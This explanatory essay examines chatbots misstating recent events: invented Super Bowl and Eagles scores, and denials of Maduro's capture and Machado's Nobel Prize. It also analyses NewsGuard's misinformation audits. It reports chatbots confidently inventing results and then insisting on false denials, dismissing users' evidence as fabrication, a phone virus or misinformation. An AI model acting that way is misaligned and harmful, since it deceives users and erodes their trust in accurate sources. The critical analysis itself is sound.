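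On February 8, 2023, the Associated Press asked a preview version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot for the most important thing to happen in sports over the past 24 hours. The reporters expected an answer about LeBron James, who had just broken basketball's career scoring record. O'Brien (2023), in *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron’s big day*, reports that the chatbot instead gave a detailed account of the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, which was still four days away. It said the Philadelphia Eagles had beaten the Kansas City Chiefs 31–28, gave the lengths of throws and field goals, and named three songs from Rihanna's halftime show. Kansas City won the real game 38–35, according to the fact-checking site Snopes.

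The correct parts of this account, such as the teams, their quarterbacks and the halftime singer, were public before the game. No source could yet have supplied the score or the lengths of the throws. The question asked for something that had already happened, in a week when the web was full of previews of the game. It didn't mention the Super Bowl, so it didn't presuppose that the game was over. Bing could search the web, so it may have found some of those previews and rewritten them as a match report.

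Kansas City and the San Francisco 49ers were due to play in the Super Bowl on February 11, 2024. Before the game, a user asked Google's Gemini for the betting odds and was told that the 49ers had already won 34–28, according to the technology site Hypertext. Microsoft's Copilot also described a 49ers win, by 24–21. According to Geo News' *Google, Microsoft chatbots generate fictional Super Bowl stats, highlighting GenAI's limitations* (2024), other Gemini replies favored Kansas City. MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of the Super Bowl* mentions an invented statistic crediting the Kansas City quarterback with running 286 yards with the ball, a highly improbable figure for a quarterback. Kansas City won the game 25–22 in overtime.

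Asking a chatbot about the future, such as by requesting odds, doesn't guarantee a forecast in reply. Having the correct date didn't prevent a false answer either. The reply about the 34–28 win, quoted by the sports outlet NESN, correctly gave the day's date as February 11 but placed the game on February 10.

In a later case, the user had not asked a question. On December 20, 2025, Google's app showed a user an AI-written post reporting that the Eagles had beaten the Washington Commanders 27–17 and won their division. The game was still hours away, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google app hiccup jumps the gun before the Eagles-Commanders game* (2025). The post included highlights, including a Saquon Barkley touchdown. It linked to a local station's preview, which said the Eagles could become the first team since 2004 to win the division two years running. The post apparently turned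 that possibility into a result. This case is clearer than Bing's because the linked article is known, and the system invented a score even though that article was correct.

A general warning at the bottom that AI "can make mistakes" didn't mark the score as a guess. It gave readers no more reason to doubt the score than the names of the teams.

Subodha Kumar, a professor of data science at Temple University, told the newspaper that inventions of this kind are most common for big sporting events. That may be true, but people are also more likely to notice an invented Super Bowl result than an invented minor-league one, because more people follow the Super Bowl. Kumar also mentioned false AI-generated election results and financial reports, and thought the reports might do the most harm because they can affect share prices.

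### Real events denied

On February 12, 2023, a user asked Bing where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had come out on December 16, 2022, but Bing replied that it was not out yet. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot gave the day's date correctly and then said this was before December 16, 2022. When the user objected, Bing changed its answer to say the year was 2022, according to the transcript that the programmer Willison reproduces.

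The film's release date was public long before the release, so the training text probably described the release as a future event. Bing repeated this outdated information as if it were current and denied that the film was out. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar error, in which a model can state the right year without adjusting the rest of its text to fit.

The best-documented denials date from January 2026. Early on January 3, the United States attacked Venezuela and announced it had captured President Nicolás Maduro, as Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the news. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said there had been no invasion or capture. That version of ChatGPT had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an analysis by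 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism.

Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the news. It replied that credible reporting did not support the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The Tow Center calls this reply technically accurate because it included that date. But the date does not make the whole reply accurate, because the reply also denied, without any date, that an invasion had led to Maduro's capture.

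The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Their answers suggest that a chatbot could already find accurate reports when *Wired* asked its questions.

Three days after the attack, the bioethicist Brian Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described a related failure. He had read in *The New York Times* that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, and he asked ChatGPT 5.2 why. ChatGPT wrongly replied that she had not won, and suggested that he had confused the Nobel with the Sakharov Prize, a European Parliament human rights award that she had shared in 2024.

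The Sakharov Prize was real. The model apparently had correct information about the older award and used it to explain away a newer one.

### What happens when the user objects

Earp pasted the newspaper's sentence into the chat. ChatGPT replied that it was "factually wrong", that the newspaper had apparently mixed up the two prizes, and that the error needed correcting. Earp began to wonder whether the newspaper and his memory of the headlines were both wrong. He writes that the model kept denying the award as he pushed back.

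Other chatbots have defended false claims about the present in similar ways. In the *Avatar* conversation, the user said his phone showed the year as 2023, and Bing replied that the phone might have a virus. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, and its replies called them fabrications and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries.

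A chatbot can defend a false denial without any information about the event. When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it suggested that the user's confusion might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. It could have offered the same explanation whether or not the invasion had happened, so the explanation gives the user no reason to believe the denial, though it can sound like the result of an investigation. The Tow Center worries that such replies will convince people that they have been manipulated.

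Models have reason to doubt some of what users paste into chatbots, since accepting every quotation would make them easy to mislead with false claims. But a model without search can't tell whether an unfamiliar report is forged or just new. It can doubt the report without declaring it false. In Earp's case, the model could have replied that the article might describe an award made after the model's knowledge cutoff, and suggested that he check the Nobel committee's site.

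Gemini 3 had no internet connection while it argued with Karpathy about the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologized once it could retrieve live information. The search results changed its answer, although similar evidence from Karpathy had not. One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to be wary of users' claims and to rely on their tools, but a single conversation can't establish that.

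### When a chatbot does not search

The Tow Center argues that old training data can't fully explain ChatGPT's denial about Maduro. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

Searching costs money and delays the reply, so most platforms don't do it for every question. An automated router selects whether to use search or other tools based on the prompt and its context. The companies don't publish the rules. A router could wrongly classify a question about Venezuela's president as answerable from the model's training data, because that data would have given the right answer for most of the previous decade.

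Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, gave *Wired* a different explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question, so its answer may have relied on old data. If so, a filter meant for abuse caught a question about a real event because the event sounded implausible or the question looked suspicious. Questions about the most surprising news would then be especially likely to be handled this way.

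The correct answer in the January 5 retest has another possible explanation. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" it. If the company had fixed this one topic, the retest wouldn't show that routing varies from one question to the next. Coverage had also grown by January 5, which may have made a search more likely. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same question many times within an hour and record which runs triggered a search.

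Earp's experience suggests that any fix was narrow. He asked about Machado on January 6, when her name was in the news because of Maduro's capture, and ChatGPT still denied that she had won a prize that newspapers had covered widely. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the personal blog *In That Howling Infinite*, reports a similar argument about Maduro. One blogger's account is weak evidence because readers can't check the settings or tell whether search was available.

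*Wired* called the denials "expected behavior" for models with old training data, and Marcus likewise describes language models on their own as stuck in the past. The Tow Center disagrees, arguing that a product with web search is defective if it doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events. It points out that OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search automatically depending on the question, and that Perplexity promises content from the web "in real time".

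Both positions are partly right. Old training data and a missed search explain why ChatGPT couldn't confirm the attack, but they don't explain why it denied that the attack had happened.

### When search finds false reports

Search can also introduce errors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in circulation. It gives each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and one written as if by someone trying to produce propaganda. An audit of ten chatbots yields 300 replies.

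NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares chatbot replies from August 2024 and August 2025. The share that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that had once mentioned their data cutoffs or declined to discuss sensitive topics now answered from whatever they found online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts.

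These percentages are shares of all replies, including those that gave no answer. In August 2024, chatbots answered only 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers were false. A year later they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were false. The share of answers that were false rose by about a third, and the rest of the increase in false replies came from answering more often.

The share of replies that correctly refuted the claim also rose, from 51% in 2024 to 65% in 2025. The 2024 figure is the remainder after the 49% that NewsGuard (2025) reports for false answers and non-responses combined. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and correct ones by 14. If repeating a false claim does as much harm as refuting one does good, users were slightly worse off. However, the two audits used different claims, so this small difference may mean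 little.

Results from other months show how much the choice of month matters:

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The June figures come from NewsGuard's report on 330 replies (2025), and the July figures from its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The rate of false answers was almost the same in July 2025 as in August 2024, so a comparison ending in July would have found hardly any increase. Non-responses fell more steadily over the same summer, from 12% to 5% to zero. In January 2026, the rate of false answers was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

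Scores for individual chatbots are even less certain because each is based on only 30 replies. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its replies, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in nearly 47%. Claude's 10% is three replies, and one more reply with a false claim would have raised it to 13%.

In most of these failures, the chatbot is repeating a false story it found online rather than confabulating. During fast-moving events, false reports can spread before journalists have published accurate ones, so a search may return only the false ones. Some websites exist to exploit this. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the Pravda Network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. A model that follows its instructions, searches before answering and reports what it found can still be wrong. To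 avoid these errors, a model needs to judge sources better, whereas to avoid inventing a match result, it needs to search or decline to answer.

NewsGuard's audits also can't detect false denials, because every claim they test is false. A chatbot that replied "That didn't happen" to every question would get a perfect score. Perplexity refuted every false claim in the August 2024 audit, but it has also denied Maduro's capture, which did happen. To detect both mistakes, an audit would have to mix false claims with real events that sound just as unlikely.

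Other tests also suggest that search brings mixed results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about circulating false claims and fake images. Some models repeated them even after Full Fact had published corrections, so an accurate web page is not always enough to prevent the error. However, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, even though NPR counted a search engine as failing only if all the relevant links on its first page of results were false. People who switch from a chatbot to an ordinary search can therefore still encounter bad sources.

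A chatbot can also invent an answer when its search fails, and state it confidently. In an earlier Tow Center test, published by CJR, eight AI search tools failed to identify the correct news article in more than 60% of cases. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times but expressed doubt in only fifteen replies altogether, so at least 119 of the wrong answers (89%) came without any sign of doubt. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT's search version was the only tool that answered all 200 queries. The task was to find articles, some of which publishers had blocked the tools from reading, so the failure rate doesn't apply to questions about match results.

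A reader can often tell whether a false claim came from the source or the system by opening the cited page. If the page doesn't contain the claim, as with the preview of the Eagles game, the system added it. Kumar warns that invented reports typically link to a real article, which makes them look legitimate, so a link is little evidence of accuracy until someone checks the page.

### How much individual cases can show

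One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Bing report shows that a chatbot with web access could describe an unplayed game in detail. Earp's conversation shows that a model could persist in a false denial even after receiving a newspaper's text. A long transcript also shows what a one-question test leaves out, such as the excuses a model gives and whether it withdraws the claim.

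The cases can't show how often chatbots fail, because nobody knows how many similar questions they answered correctly on the same day. People share an argument about a virus-infected phone because it is funny or alarming, but they rarely share a correct film listing. *Wired*'s comparison is more informative than most because the magazine asked several chatbots about the news at about the same time and recorded successes as well as failures, but it covered only one event.

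Screenshots also raise doubts about what happened. Silicon Republic noted that outsiders could hardly confirm the Bing conversations, although several users and news sites reported similar replies. Details can also change as outlets repeat a story. Hypertext attributes the reply about a 34–28 Super Bowl to Gemini, while NESN attributes the same score to ChatGPT. The user had posted the screenshot in the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, which may explain the confusion. Hypertext's summary also lists ChatGPT among the chatbots that gave wrong answers about the game, but according to the article itself, ChatGPT gave no answer. A count based on headlines would have wrongly included ChatGPT among the chatbots that made up a result.

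A developer may also change a product before anyone can repeat a test. Microsoft restricted chats with Bing within days of the *Avatar* argument, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*. A limit on chats may shorten an argument, but it doesn't correct the first false answer. If OpenAI did correct the answer to the Maduro question within hours, anyone who tried it that evening would have found nothing wrong. NewsGuard warns that its results may differ weeks later for the same reason, and that a user's location, subscription and earlier conversations can also affect them.

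The early cases are mostly invented results, and those from January 2026 are denials. A handful of stories chosen for their news value can't establish a trend from invention to denial, or show that training against false premises caused one. The *Avatar* denial of 2023 and the Google app's invented score of December 2025 also don't fit such a trend.

These stories seem to conflict with the test by Pęzik and colleagues, in which several leading models declined at least 95% of questions about events after their cutoffs. Part of the explanation may be that chatbots receive so many questions that even a low rate of confabulation gives journalists plenty of examples to report. If a chatbot received a million questions a day about such events, answered without searching, and confabulated in 1% of cases, it would produce 10,000 confabulated answers a day.

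The prompts also differed. The test prompt made it easy to decline, while Earp asked why Machado had won a prize, which left the model to accept, question or reject the premise. The products had changed too, so the test's figures for GPT-4o don't describe ChatGPT 5.2.

The test may have counted some false denials as refusals. Its grader marked replies as refusals if they declined or evaded a question, and a reply such as "Machado did not win the prize" doesn't answer why she won it. If the grader treated such replies as evasions, a model could have a refusal rate of 99% and still make false claims. Researchers could check by rereading the replies marked as refusals and separating "I don't know" from "That didn't happen".

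The companies that run chatbots are best placed to measure how often confabulated answers about recent events occur in ordinary use. They could draw a random sample of real questions about recent events, record whether each one triggered a search, and have people check the answers against later news reports. The sample would need to include conversations in which users noticed nothing wrong, since a person who believes an invented answer has no reason to report it.
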